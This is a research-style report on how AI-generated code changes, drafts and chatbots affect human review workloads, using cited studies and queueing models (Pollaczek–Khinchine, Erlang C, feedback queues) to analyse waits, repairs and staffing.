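The total number of changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to 1.5 times, so each reviewer faced about twice as many changes. Since each author's output also doubled, the number of authors must have grown by about half, roughly in line with the number of reviewers. The load on each reviewer therefore rose because each author submitted more changes.

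Reviewers in a software company have other work, so they can review more for a while by taking time from it. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) report in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* that the median developer they surveyed at another large company spent 6 to 10 hours a week on reviews. Doubling that would take up to a quarter of a 40-hour week away from other work.

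At the company He and colleagues studied, much of the adjustment came from changing what counted as a review. They call a human review substantive if the reviewer wrote at least one comment, and silent if the reviewer approved the change without commenting. The first two columns of the table give the approximate share of each. The last two columns give those shares multiplied by the growth in changes and divided by the growth in reviewers.

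| Type of review | Share of changes before | Share of changes after | Growth in number | Growth per reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% | 2.4 times | 1.6 times |
| Substantive human review | 39% | 21% | 1.7 times | 1.1 times |
| Silent human approval | 50% | 50% | 3.1 times | 2.1 times |
| Automated review | 19% | 84% | 14 times | – |

The growth figures are rough because they combine rounded shares with a volume measured from early 2025, but they agree well with a direct count. The median reviewer commented on about 3 changes a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled.

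So the total amount of substantive human review rose, even as its share of changes fell by almost half. Each reviewer seems to have had room for a roughly fixed number of careful reviews. The extra changes got a quick approval, an automated review or both. (Why people check less under load is a question about behaviour, which a later section takes up.)

### Did the changes take longer?

The company labels changes that it attributes to AI. He and colleagues compared labelled and unlabelled changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for the number of lines and files. After the June 2025 announcement, labelled changes waited about 15% longer for their first human review and took about 20% longer to get from that review to merge. They received about 9% more human comments but went through no more rounds of revision, so repeated rework doesn't seem to explain the delay.

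The 20% is the gap between labelled and unlabelled changes in the same queue in the same month, so it cannot measure the effect of volume. If a crowded queue delays all changes equally, that delay cancels out in the comparison.

The company-wide times are more relevant to queueing. He and colleagues tracked the 90th percentile of time from first commit (the first saved piece of work) to merge, the time within which nine in ten changes were merged. It rose to about 66 hours during 2025 and then fell. For changes that received a substantive human review, it rose from about 63 hours before the surge to a peak near 114, and was still around 73 in 2026.

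The overall recovery therefore came mainly from sending a smaller share of changes through substantive review, not from faster reviewing. But congestion may not explain all of the increase in time in that queue. If the easiest changes were the first to skip substantive review, the remaining changes would have taken longer on average even without congestion.

### What the company's figures can and cannot show

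The company did not assign AI tools at random, and early adopters were submitting far more changes than their colleagues before they started using AI. Comparing developers with their own past removes steady differences like this, but it cannot rule out that some people adopted AI just as they were about to become busier. The estimated average effect of adoption also ranges from about 14% to 42%, depending on the statistical method. He and colleagues are more confident that AI raised output than they are about the size of the increase.

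The evidence on review is weaker than the evidence on output. The shares in the table describe one company over time, with no similar company for comparison. Some of the shift also came from management's decision, late in the period, to start routing changes through AI review and automatic approval. The volume of changes made that decision attractive, but another company might have hired more reviewers or let the queue grow.

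Changes with the AI label are also hard to compare with those without it. Developers may have given AI the safer or more tedious changes, and adjusting for size only partly corrects for that. By April 2026, about 90% of changes had the label, so the unlabelled ones had become an unusual comparison group.

Quality appeared to hold steady. The share of changes that developers merged fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but the measures are coarse. A high merge rate means less when reviewers are approving more changes without comment, and a revert happens only after someone has noticed a fault. Neither measure would detect working code that will be hard to maintain.

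AI was also unusually likely to raise output at this company, which had unlimited tools, many new projects and a public target. Most companies will probably see a smaller surge, and its effect on their reviewers will depend on how busy those reviewers already were.

### When the review stage speeds up too

AI that can write changes quickly can also review them quickly, but this may not restore the balance between writing and review, because faster review encourages more submissions.

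*Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) studied an AI reviewer that GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, introduced in February 2025. The AI reviewer comments on a change, but a human maintainer still decides whether to merge it. The study compared 689 maintainers whose projects began using the AI reviewer with 1,902 who never did. After adoption, maintainers reviewed about 10% more changes, and each change had about 14% more review comments.

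The source of the extra changes shifted from people to automated accounts. Submissions from people jumped in the first month, returned to normal and then fell below those in the comparison group, while submissions from automated accounts rose steadily. Most of these accounts follow fixed rules, such as updating a library when a new version appears, and are not AI agents. People's changes also became smaller, so the maintainers' workload may have grown less than the number of submissions did. Maintainers could choose when to start using the tool, and some may have adopted it because they expected a busy period.

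The developers surveyed by Newman and colleagues had wide access to AI for both writing and reviewing code. Of those asked, 68% said AI had made their reviewing faster and 11% said slower. But 56% said that keeping up with the volume and pace of reviews had become harder since AI-assisted coding began, and 22% said easier. Both results can be true, because reviewers who spend less time on each review can still fall behind if code arrives faster than they can review it. Those who used AI for reviewing had no less difficulty than the others, and slightly more by one measure, perhaps because overloaded reviewers were the first to try it. Only about 9% of the people invited took part, so the exact percentages may not hold for the whole company.

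Some projects do reach decisions faster with AI reviewers. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, examined 1.02 million reviewed changes in 207 public projects. In two of the three patterns of adoption they identified, reviews that AI agents started, or that involved several agents, were faster than reviews by people alone. They found no matching improvement in review quality. Their measure of speed favors AI because it divides the days a review takes by the size of the change, and the agents tended to be involved in larger changes.

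### Why agents' changes often merge faster in public projects

Several studies of public code seem to contradict the 20% delay. They look at changes written by *coding agents*, AI programs that can carry out a whole task and submit the result. Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025), in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, measured the time from submission to acceptance in popular projects. The median was 3.9 hours for changes by people and 18 minutes for those by OpenAI's Codex, but 17.2 hours for those by GitHub Copilot.

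Agents' changes also have less of a speed advantage than they did, having gone from merging more than ten times as fast as human changes to about three times as fast. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) collected the histories of 2,860 public projects for *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*. Between May 2025 and early 2026, the median time to merge an agent's change rose from about 20 minutes to between 2 and 3 hours, while the median for human changes rose from about 5 hours to 8.

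Less review explains part of the early gap in merge speed. In mid-2025, projects merged over half of agents' changes with no human review. By February 2026 that share was about 12%, slightly below the 14% for human changes. Agents' changes still merged about three times as fast, so skipped reviews can't explain the remaining gap.

Who did the reviewing probably matters more. Agarwal and colleagues found that, in an average project, the submitter was the only person in the discussion for 40% of agents' changes and 22% of human ones. Somebody else took part for about 25% of agents' changes and 48% of human ones. A developer who checks their own agent's work does not wait for a colleague, so there is no queue to measure.

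People's part in code review can also differ when an agent wrote the code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compared changes by agents and people in the same projects. The paper's counts imply that a person commented on about 30% of the changes in each group. But about a quarter of the human comments on agents' changes were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix an error, compared with under 2% of those on people's changes. Among changes that were reviewed, people alone reviewed 8% of those by agents and 25% of those by people.

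People skip independent review as well. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) looked at fixes for slow software and found that someone other than the author approved 35% of agents' changes and 53% of human ones. Of the changes without that approval, 61% of the human ones were still merged, mostly because people merged their own work, compared with 12% of the agents'. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026), by contrast, found that agents' changes were more likely than human ones to be merged by whoever submitted them. The difference may depend on whether the person running the agent has permission to merge.

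**Smaller changes** are a less convincing explanation, because findings differ on whether agents' changes are smaller. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) found that agents' changes touched less code than human ones. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) found that, in files that configure servers and networks, the median agent change was more than three times as long as the median human one. At the company with the doubling target, AI-authored changes were also larger and slower than the others.

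The size of a change does seem to matter for particular agents. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, compared five agents with people. Only Copilot and Codex made significantly shorter changes than people did, and only their changes merged faster by more than a negligible margin. Claude Code's changes were longer than the human ones and took about the same time to merge.

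**Selection** has the most support. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues sampled equal numbers of merged changes by agents and people from each project and period, for a total of 2,275 each. This removed much of the distortion that arises when agents are more active in fast-moving projects. The remaining difference in speed was small. A randomly chosen Codex change would be quicker than a randomly chosen human change about 60% of the time, ignoring ties. Copilot's changes were slower than human ones in the earlier study by Li and colleagues but slightly faster in the balanced sample.

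The infrastructure study shows how strongly the choice of projects can affect a result. It measured how often changes merged rather than how long they took, but the same problem applies. Overall, agents' changes that did not disclose their origin merged 8.5 percentage points more often than human changes. Within the same project, and after adjusting for size, tool and month, they merged 4 points less often.

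Developers also give agents different work. In Li and colleagues' data, 21% of Codex's changes were to documentation, which is usually quick to check, compared with 8% of people's. Median merge times also exclude the changes that reviewers turned down. Reviewers in that sample accepted 77% of people's changes, 65% of Codex's and 38% of Copilot's, so the agents' merge times cover a smaller share of their work.

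Selection and self-review probably explain most of the speed advantage, with size contributing for some agents. This is consistent with the company's experience, because a public project can merge an agent's change in minutes when its owner is watching, while changes that need a second person wait longer than before. The median for human changes rose from 5 hours to 8, as one would expect if reviewers were becoming busier. But Agarwal and colleagues had no comparison group of projects without agents, so something else may have slowed the human changes.

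### Papers submitted to a scientific conference

Scientific conferences also depend on people to review work that AI can help write. The 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence received more than 23,000 papers, and Xu and colleagues note that an AI system reviewed them within a day. The number of submissions doesn't measure how busy the human reviewers were, but if each paper needs three human reviews and each reviewer can take four papers, a conference of that size needs more than 17,000 reviewers.

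Many conferences recruit reviewers from among their authors, so the number of potential reviewers grows with submissions when the extra papers come from new people. If AI instead lets the same authors write twice as many papers each, the number of potential reviewers stays the same and the load on each one doubles. Roughly the same thing happened at the software company, where the numbers of authors and reviewers grew at about the same rate but each author submitted twice as much.

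## What happens when automated output must be checked and some of it comes back?

Checking an automated draft is usually faster than doing the task from scratch, but a missed error can take hours to repair. The queue can get longer even if review and repair together take less time on average than manual work. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, May 2026) shows when this happens.

Their model has one human team with one queue. The team either does a task by hand or receives an automated draft, which costs it no time to produce. Someone reviews the draft for a time r. If an error escapes the review, the team later spends a time R repairing it. The human time for an automated task is therefore

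r + M × R

where M is 1 if an error escapes and 0 otherwise. If errors escape with probability p, the average human time is r + p × (average R).

In the paper's main example, manual work averages one hour per task and varies little, with a c² of 0.10. Reviewing an automated draft always takes half an hour. Errors escape from 15% of drafts, and repairing one takes 2 hours 20 minutes on average. Repairs therefore add an average of 21 minutes per task, bringing the average automated task to 51 minutes, or 0.85 hours. The team saves an average of 9 minutes per task, but task times vary much more. Out of 100 automated tasks, 85 take half an hour and the other 15 take an average of 2 hours 50 minutes. Those 15 use half of the team's time, and c² rises to 1.25.

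### From human time to waiting time

A newly arrived task must wait for the task in progress to finish and then for all the tasks already in the queue. If λ tasks arrive per hour and wait an average of W hours in the queue, then by Little's law the queue holds an average of λ × W tasks. At an average of m hours each, they take λ × W × m hours to complete.

The rest of the task in progress takes a little geometry. Draw a graph of the time left on the current task. A task that takes T hours starts at height T and counts down to zero over T hours, which traces a triangle of area T²/2. With λ tasks an hour, the average height of the graph is λ × E[T²]/2, where E[T²] is the average of the squared times, or *second moment*. Adding the two parts gives W = λ × E[T²]/2 + λ × W × m, and so

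W = λ × E[T²] / (2 × (1 − λ × m))

This is the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula again, since the second moment equals m² × (1 + c²), and this form shows why long tasks matter so much. A three-hour task takes six times as long as a half-hour one but adds 36 times as much to the second moment, because more tasks arrive during it and each waits longer.

For automated tasks, the second moment is r² + 2 × r × p × E[R] + p × E[R²]. In the example, this is 1.63, compared with 1.10 for manual work. The table gives the resulting averages in hours.

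| Tasks per hour | Wait, manual | Wait, automated | Wait plus human time, manual | Wait plus human time, automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 1.55 | 1.56 |
| 0.7 | 1.28 | 1.40 | 2.28 | 2.25 |
| 0.8 | 2.20 | 2.03 | 3.20 | 2.88 |
| 0.9 | 4.95 | 3.11 | 5.95 | 3.96 |

Automation lengthens the queue when fewer than about 0.76 tasks arrive an hour and shortens it when more do. At 0.5 tasks an hour, the manual team is idle half the time, so saving 9 minutes a task shortens the queue less than the uneven work lengthens it. At 0.9, the manual team has only 10% of its capacity to spare. Automation raises that to 23.5%, which more than offsets the effect of the uneven work.

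The last two columns make the effect look less serious. In this example, automation lengthens waits at every rate below 0.76 tasks an hour, but it lengthens the average total time only between about 0.48 and 0.67, and never by much more than a minute. Individual tasks can differ widely from that average. At 0.5 tasks an hour, an automated task takes about 1.2 hours in total without an escaped error and about 3.5 hours with one.

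### Rare errors with long repairs

The damage depends on both the amount of repair work and how it is spread across tasks. In the next table, review still takes half an hour and repair still averages 21 minutes across all tasks, but the repairs fall on fewer tasks in each successive row. For simplicity, all repairs within each row take the same time.

| Errors that escape | Time to repair each (hours) | c² of human time | Wait at 0.5 tasks an hour | Wait at 0.9 tasks an hour |
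|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 1 | 0.3 | 0.41 | 1.8 |
| 15% | 2.33 | 1.0 | 0.62 | 2.7 |
| 5% | 7 | 3.2 | 1.33 | 5.8 |
| 1% | 35 | 16.8 | 5.59 | 24.6 |
| Manual work | – | 0.1 | 0.55 | 4.95 |

Average human time is 0.85 hours in each of the automated rows, so a manager who tracked only that average would see no difference between them. Yet when one task in a hundred has an error that takes most of a working week to repair, the average wait is about ten times as long as with manual work if tasks arrive at 0.5 an hour, and about five times as long if they arrive at 0.9. A trial of 100 automated tasks would have a 37% chance of including no such errors, in which case the team would conclude that automated tasks take half an hour of human time.

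The more time automation saves, the more irregular the automated work can be before its queue becomes longer than the manual one. Bartolucci and Vivo derive this limit as a maximum value of c². With the example's saving of 15%, the limit is 0.75 at 0.5 tasks an hour and 2.6 at 0.9 tasks an hour. If automation halved the human time per task, the limit at 0.5 tasks an hour would be 5.6.

Shorter reviews can backfire for the same reason. Suppose the team in the main example cuts its reviews from 30 minutes to 24, and the share of errors that escape rises from 15% to 18%. Average human time falls from 0.85 hours to 0.82, but the wait at 0.5 tasks an hour rises from 0.71 hours to 0.73. (Bartolucci and Vivo also work out how much a reviewer should check as the queue grows, which a later section takes up.)

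More accurate drafts may mostly reduce the time spent checking rather than the number of errors that escape. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a reviewer who keeps looking until another minute of checking costs more than it is expected to save. The reviewer stops at the same remaining risk however good the draft was. A better tool therefore shortens reviews without changing the escape rate, until the tool is so accurate that checking is not worthwhile at all.

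### Automating only some of the tasks

In the model, automating half of the tasks never gives the shortest wait if the team could keep up both with all tasks automated and with none. At 0.5 tasks an hour, automating a random half gives a wait of 0.63 hours, compared with 0.55 hours with no automation and 0.71 with full automation. At 0.9 tasks an hour, it gives a wait of 3.66 hours, which is also between the waits for no automation and full automation.

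Let x be the share of tasks that the team automates. The mean and second moment of human time are both linear in x. Setting the wait equal to a particular value therefore gives a linear equation in x, which has at most one solution unless the wait is the same for every x. A wait that fell and then rose would take some values twice, so as x increases the wait can only rise or only fall. It is therefore shortest when the team automates either none of the tasks or all of them.

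This result depends on all tasks being alike. If half are routine, with errors escaping from 3% of drafts, and half are novel, with errors escaping from 27%, the overall rate is still 15%. Automating only the routine half then gives a wait of 0.33 hours at 0.5 tasks an hour, well below the wait under either full automation or none. At 0.9 tasks an hour the wait is 1.25 hours, compared with 3.11 under full automation. Bartolucci and Vivo accept that partial automation makes sense when tasks differ. Tasks differ in nearly any real office, so the all-or-nothing result is a poor guide to policy.

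Their result for overloaded teams is more useful. If 1.1 tasks arrive an hour and each takes an hour by hand, the queue grows without limit. To stabilise it, the team must automate enough tasks to bring the average work arriving per hour below one hour. The condition is λ × (m manual − x × (m manual − m automated)) < 1, which rearranges to

x > (λ × m manual − 1) / (λ × (m manual − m automated))

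With the example's figures, this threshold is 0.1/0.165, or about 61% of tasks. At exactly 61%, the queue would be stable, but the long-run average wait would exceed 1,000 hours. The wait falls to 26 hours if the team automates 80% of tasks and to 14 hours if it automates all of them. If more than about 1.18 tasks arrive per hour, even full automation can't keep the queue stable.

The condition does not include drafting speed. If review and repair together take as long as manual work, an overloaded team will stay overloaded however much it automates, even if drafts are instant.

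### How far the example depends on its assumptions

Manual work in the example is unusually regular, with a c² of 0.10, or a standard deviation of 19 minutes around an average of an hour. If manual c² were above about 0.63 and the automated figures stayed the same, automation would shorten the wait at every arrival rate. The automated figures might change too, since tasks whose times vary a lot when done by hand probably also vary in review time, but the comparison should start from a measured manual c².

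Bartolucci and Vivo treat a team of five as a single worker who is five times as fast. In their model, a long repair delays every task waiting behind it, whereas in a real team it occupies one person while the other four keep working. This simplification can change whether automation lengthens the wait. With five people and 2.5 tasks an hour, the model gives waits of 6.6 minutes for manual work and 8.5 for automated. The Erlang C formula, adjusted for irregular service times, gives about 1.7 minutes for manual work and 1.5 for automated.

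A larger team does not remove the problem when repairs are rarer and longer. If 5% of drafts need a seven-hour repair, the same method gives a wait of about 2.8 minutes with five people, which is still longer than with manual work. In a blog post about simulated queues, Mazzucco reports that extra workers reduced the harm from occasional long jobs but did not eliminate it.

The model treats each repair as part of the review, done by the same person in one sitting. In practice, an escaped error comes to light days or weeks later and joins the queue as a new job. The amount of work is the same, so the stability condition doesn't change, but the waits do. If repairs return at effectively random times, the second moment loses its middle term, 2 × r × p × E[R]. At 0.5 tasks an hour, the wait drops from 0.71 hours to 0.55, the same as for manual work. Tasks with an escaped error now wait twice,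 which brings the average total wait per task to 0.64 hours. By that measure, automation starts to help at about 0.69 tasks an hour instead of 0.76.

Both changes weaken the paper's example but don't overturn its argument. The example is a mild case, and a small change in the set-up can change its result in either direction. But the waits for one-in-a-hundred errors are far too long for either change to account for them.

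Delays in returned work also cause a problem, because the extra work arrives after the team has adjusted to its new workload. *The restricted Erlang-R Queue* (2016) deals with the same problem in emergency departments, where several nurses share the patients and each patient needs a nurse again after a gap. The gap is typically much longer than the care, so the nurses' current workload depends on patients who arrived some time ago.

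### Drafts that go back for another try

When the reviewer catches an error, they send the draft back to the machine, which produces a new draft that also needs review. Lajos Takács analysed this kind of loop in *A Single-Server Queue with Feedback* (1963), which grew out of problems in telephone traffic. In his model, each job that finishes service rejoins the queue with probability p.

The total number of jobs reaching the reviewer per hour, new and returning, must equal the new arrivals plus a fraction p of that same total. Solving for the total gives

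total arrivals = λ/(1 − p)

*Computing Customers Sojourn Times in Jackson Networks Distribution Functions and Moments* (2021) gives this rate and the probability that a job goes through the server exactly k times, (1 − p) × p^(k−1). A job makes 1/(1 − p) passes on average. The queue is stable only if λ × s is below 1 − p, a condition that *Strategic Customer Behavior in an M/M/1 Feedback Queue* (2021) restates from Takács's paper.

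In the claims office, 6 new drafts an hour reach a reviewer who takes an average of 8 minutes per review. If arrivals are random and review times are exponential, a draft spends an average total of s/(1 − p − λ × s) at the review stage over all its passes, where s is the average review time, λ is the arrival rate of new drafts, and p is the probability that a reviewed draft comes back for another review.

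| Drafts sent back | Reviews per hour | Reviewer's utilisation | Average total time at review (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0.80 | 40 |
| 5% | 6.3 | 0.84 | 53 |
| 10% | 6.7 | 0.89 | 80 |
| 15% | 7.1 | 0.94 | 160 |
| 20% | 7.5 | 1.00 | grows without limit |

Sending back 15% of drafts quadruples the time each claim takes, even though the office receives no more claims and each review still takes 8 minutes. A reviewer who was busy only half the time would hardly notice the same rate of return.

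In the model, a second review takes as long as a first one, which probably overestimates the time needed when the reviewer remembers the case. *Queues with Instantaneous Feedback*, which mentions inspection and rework as an application, allows for two kinds of job with different service times.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which presents OpenAI's test of AI models on professional tasks, uses the same arithmetic to estimate how long a task takes when an expert keeps asking a model for new versions until one is satisfactory. Experts preferred GPT-5's work to a professional's 39% of the time. If each version has that chance of being accepted, the expert needs 1/0.39, or about 2.6, reviews per task on average. At 109 minutes per review plus a few minutes for each new version, the task would take about 290 minutes, compared with 404 unaided. The older GPT-4o won 12.5% of the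 time, so the expert would need eight reviews on average and would take more than twice as long as working unaided.

Requiring the output to beat a professional's is a strict standard, and Patwardhan and colleagues expect acceptance rates and review speed to improve with practice. Current models are also much better than GPT-5. But even better drafts would still need review, and Lijo calculates that if an expert spends 109 minutes checking each output, the work would be at most 3.7 times as fast, even if the drafts were instant and perfect.

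### How long review really takes

Bartolucci and Vivo chose their figures for illustration rather than measuring them. Several recent studies have timed people working from AI drafts, but none was designed to fit a queueing model.

In GDPval, reviewing the work took 27% as long as doing the task, but the experts were grading it, not correcting it for use. *Large language models versus expert clinicians in optimizing Chinese patient education materials*, a study of leaflets for patients with jaw disorders, found a similar ratio.

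Two hospital studies found no clear time savings from AI drafts. Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, randomly assigned eye doctors to edit AI drafts or write from a template, and 17 completed the trial. Those with AI drafts were about a minute faster on discharge summaries and about a minute slower on referral letters, but neither difference was statistically significant. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* compared emergency clinicians' notes with and without AI drafts and found almost no difference in editing time.

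| Work | By hand (minutes) | With an AI draft (minutes) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional tasks in GDPval | 404 | 109 (grading only) | 0.27 |
| Patient leaflets | 18.5 | 5.1 | 0.28 |
| Discharge summaries | 7.4 | 6.4 | 0.87 |
| Referral letters | 2.8 | 3.7 | 1.31 |
| Emergency notes | 18.4 | 19.2 | 1.04 |

The paper assumes 0.5, which is in the middle of this wide range. If review took 27% as long as manual work instead, and nothing else in the example changed, automation would start to shorten the wait at about 0.31 tasks an hour rather than 0.76. For the referral letters, where the estimated time rose, automation would lengthen the queue even without counting the time spent repairing errors.

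AI drafts may save the least time on short documents because a doctor still has to read the draft and the record, and there is little typing to save. Similarly, *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* found that clinicians who used the drafts wrote their replies faster but spent longer reading first, so the total time hardly changed. These times don't measure quality, and doctors in the randomised trial produced better documents in most respects with AI drafts. That trial used a small, fast model from early 2025.

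Automation can shorten a process by reducing waiting time alone. Clinicians finished AI-assisted emergency notes 3.4 hours earlier for admitted patients because they started them sooner, even though editing took just as long.

The leaflet study is the only one of these that reports a spread suitable for the formula. If its "±" figures are standard deviations, writing a leaflet by hand took 18.5 minutes (standard deviation 4.2) and reviewing an AI draft took 5.1 (standard deviation 1.8). That makes c² about 0.05 for writing and 0.12 for review, so manual work can be very regular. If a clinician who spends half the time writing leaflets by hand switched to reviewing AI drafts, the average wait would fall from 10 minutes to about 30 seconds. But if one leaflet in a hundred later needed a repair of nearly four hours, the wait would return to 10 minutes, even though the average human time per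 leaflet would still be 60% lower than when writing by hand.

### How often errors come back

Repairs are harder to measure than reviews because someone has to connect each repair to the work that caused it. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, did this for code changes in popular public projects. They looked for later fixes to the same files, then used human annotators and an AI judge to decide whether each fix corrected the original change. Within 30 days, 4.5% of coding agents' merged changes received such a fix. Over the same period and within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes as for people's.

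These rates are well below the 15% in Bartolucci and Vivo's example. People did only 27% of the repairs, and the agent that made the original change did most of the rest. People therefore repaired about one in eighty of the agents' merged changes, although they may also have had to review the agents' repairs. The study counts only faults fixed within a month, so the true number of errors that got past checking is higher.

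At the software company with the doubling target, AI-authored changes brought no disproportionate rise in bug fixes. After adjusting for how busy the developers were, He and colleagues put the difference in fixes within a week at 0.3 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 2 points. In the public projects, 3.7% of agents' changes and 2.3% of people's needed a fix over the shared period. This 1.4-point gap is within the company study's margin of error, so the two results are compatible.

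*For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in medicine, cites a study of notes made with speech recognition in which human review cut the share with clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. That is closer to the example's 15%, though not every such error would lead to a repair. According to the review, researchers rarely measure how much editing these drafts need.

There is even less data on how long repairs take. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) timed developers on real tasks that were randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. In the screen-recorded portion of the data, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output. Lijo reanalysed the study's public data and found that developers spent an average of 14.9 minutes per task on fixes after code review when they could use AI, and 9.7 minutes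 when they could not. The difference was not statistically significant, and it concerns problems that reviewers caught, so it is weak evidence about errors they missed.

As in the model, many changes by coding agents seem to take little effort to review, while a few take a great deal. Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, examined 33,707 changes by agents and found that 28.3% merged within a minute, while others drew long exchanges. But they measured effort by counting comments and reviews, not hours. Almost all the instant merges also came from one agent, Codex. 43% of its changes merged that quickly, compared with 0.1% of GitHub Copilot's. Many of the instant merges were probably self-approved, like the fast merges discussed earlier.

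To estimate c², a team would need to follow individual tasks from first review to last repair and record the human time for each, which none of these studies did. The timing of fixes in public projects suggests that a one-week trial would miss about half of the repairs made within 30 days, as well as any made later.

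## What happens when the automated stage sorts cases for people?

Some automated stages decide which cases people see, or in what order. A support chatbot answers the questions it can and leaves the rest to staff, while hospital software moves suspicious scans to the front of a radiologist's queue. Removing cases reduces people's work, but usually by a smaller proportion than it reduces the number of cases. Reordering cases doesn't change the amount of work, so it mainly moves waiting from some cases to others.

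### Removing the easy cases

Suppose a support team handles 100 cases a day. Sixty take 5 minutes each and forty take 20, which makes 1,100 minutes of work, or 11 minutes per case. The company then adds a chatbot that resolves 50 of the short cases. The team now has half as many cases, but the 10 short and 40 long ones that remain still take 850 minutes. The work has fallen by only 23%, and the average case now takes 17 minutes.

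Average handling time would rise by more than half, even though each kind of case would take exactly as long as before. A manager might think the staff had slowed down unless they averaged short and long cases separately.

A mistake about staffing does more harm. Say the team has four people who each spend six hours a day on cases, for a total capacity of 1,440 minutes a day. The waits in the table come from the Erlang C formula, adjusted for how much case lengths vary, and assume that cases arrive at random.

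| Team | Cases for people | Minutes of work | Utilisation | Average wait (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four people, no chatbot | 100 | 1,100 | 0.76 | 4.5 |
| Four people with the chatbot | 50 | 850 | 0.59 | 1.6 |
| Three people with the chatbot | 50 | 850 | 0.79 | 9.4 |
| Two people with the chatbot | 50 | 850 | 1.18 | grows without limit |

Halving the team to match its halved caseload leaves two people with 850 minutes of work a day and 720 minutes to do it in. They fall behind by 130 minutes a day, or seven or eight cases. In general, cutting staff in proportion to case numbers multiplies utilisation by the new average handling time divided by the old one, here 17/11. At that ratio, any team that was more than 65% busy before the chatbot would be overloaded after the cut. The cut would be safe only if the chatbot resolved a random half of the cases, short and long alike.

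Cutting the team to three people roughly matches the fall in work, but customers with hard questions still wait twice as long as before. Fewer people serve the queue, and each case ahead in it takes longer. If the chatbot answers at once, the average wait over all 100 customers is 4.7 minutes, almost the same as before, because those with easy questions now hardly wait.

As with faster drafting, removing cases can't delay the ones that remain if the team keeps all four people, serves cases in order of arrival and spends no more time on each one than before. Removing a case has the same effect on the others as cutting its service time to zero.

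### The cost of a failed attempt

In operations research, a *gatekeeper* is a first stage that resolves some cases and refers the others, such as a family doctor who treats most patients and sends a few to a specialist. Shumsky and Pinker (2003), in *Gatekeepers and Referrals in Services*, assume that a gatekeeper's chance of success falls as the problem gets more complex. They use the costs of treatment at each level to work out what share of cases the gatekeeper should refer.

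They also consider gatekeepers who know more than the firm about their own ability and the difficulty of each case. Bonuses based only on referral rates do not always produce the best result then, and the firm may also need to reward the number of customers served. A company that judges a chatbot by its referral rate alone runs a similar risk, since making it hard for customers to reach a person also lowers the rate.

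For the human queue, the important cost is the time people spend on cases that the machine has already failed to resolve. The person may have to read the transcript, undo a wrong answer or ask the customer to start again. Suppose a case takes a person h minutes without a chatbot and h + e minutes after a failed attempt. If the chatbot succeeds with probability p, the average human time is (1 − p) × (h + e), which is less than h only when

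p > e/(h + e)

If each case the chatbot fails to resolve takes staff 2 extra minutes, the chatbot has to resolve at least 29% of 5-minute cases to save any staff time, but only 9% of 20-minute cases. A low success rate can therefore be worthwhile on long cases, because each success saves more staff time.

In the support team example, 50 cases a day reach people after the chatbot has failed to resolve them. If each of these takes two extra minutes, that adds 100 minutes a day, so the chatbot saves 150 minutes instead of 250. For the team of three, utilisation rises from 0.79 to 0.88 and the average wait increases from about 9 minutes to 23. If each took five extra minutes, the chatbot would save no time.

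Customers lose time on failed attempts too. *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants choose between a live agent, who has a queue but always solves the problem, and a bot that starts at once but fails with a known probability. If the bot fails, the customer has to queue for a second service stage. If the bot doesn't change the wait or service time for a person, trying it first saves time on average only when its attempt takes less than p × (wait + service), where p is the bot's chance of success. With three people on the support team, waiting for a person and being served take about 26 minutes on average, so a 5-minute bot has to succeed more than about 19% of the time. A customer who knows their problem is unusual may do better to go straight to a person.

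In *Staffing and routing in a two-tier call centre*, Hasija, Pinker and Shumsky (2005) compare a call centre that has gatekeepers with one staffed only by experts. They find that when waiting is expensive, sending customers directly to the experts is better unless the gatekeepers are highly skilled.

### Chatbots and human agents side by side

Dada, Hathaway and Kagan (2026), in *Customer Service Operations*, apply the gatekeeper idea to companies that can offer a chatbot, live agents or both. Each gatekeeper works through a fixed list of possible solutions, each with its own handling time and chance of success. After a failure, a live agent can try the next solution or transfer the customer to an expert. In a *warm transfer*, the agent stays to explain the problem and may have to wait for an expert to be free. In a *cold transfer*, the agent puts the customer in the expert's queue and moves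 on, and the expert needs more time for the case.

A chatbot can serve any number of customers at once, so its own time is hardly a constraint. In the model, it therefore tries every solution it has before transferring the customer. All its transfers are cold, the kind that creates more work for experts.

In one numerical example, a company's best choice without a chatbot is to have three agents who transfer every customer they can't help at the first attempt. Adding a chatbot and changing nothing else raises profit by 41%. The company does better still with two agents who never transfer anyone and a chatbot that resolves 29% of its requests. The chatbot replaces one agent and makes it worthwhile for the other two to see each problem through, which gives customers better service. In other examples, where chatbots are cheap to train and wages are higher, the best design has no live agents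 at the first level.

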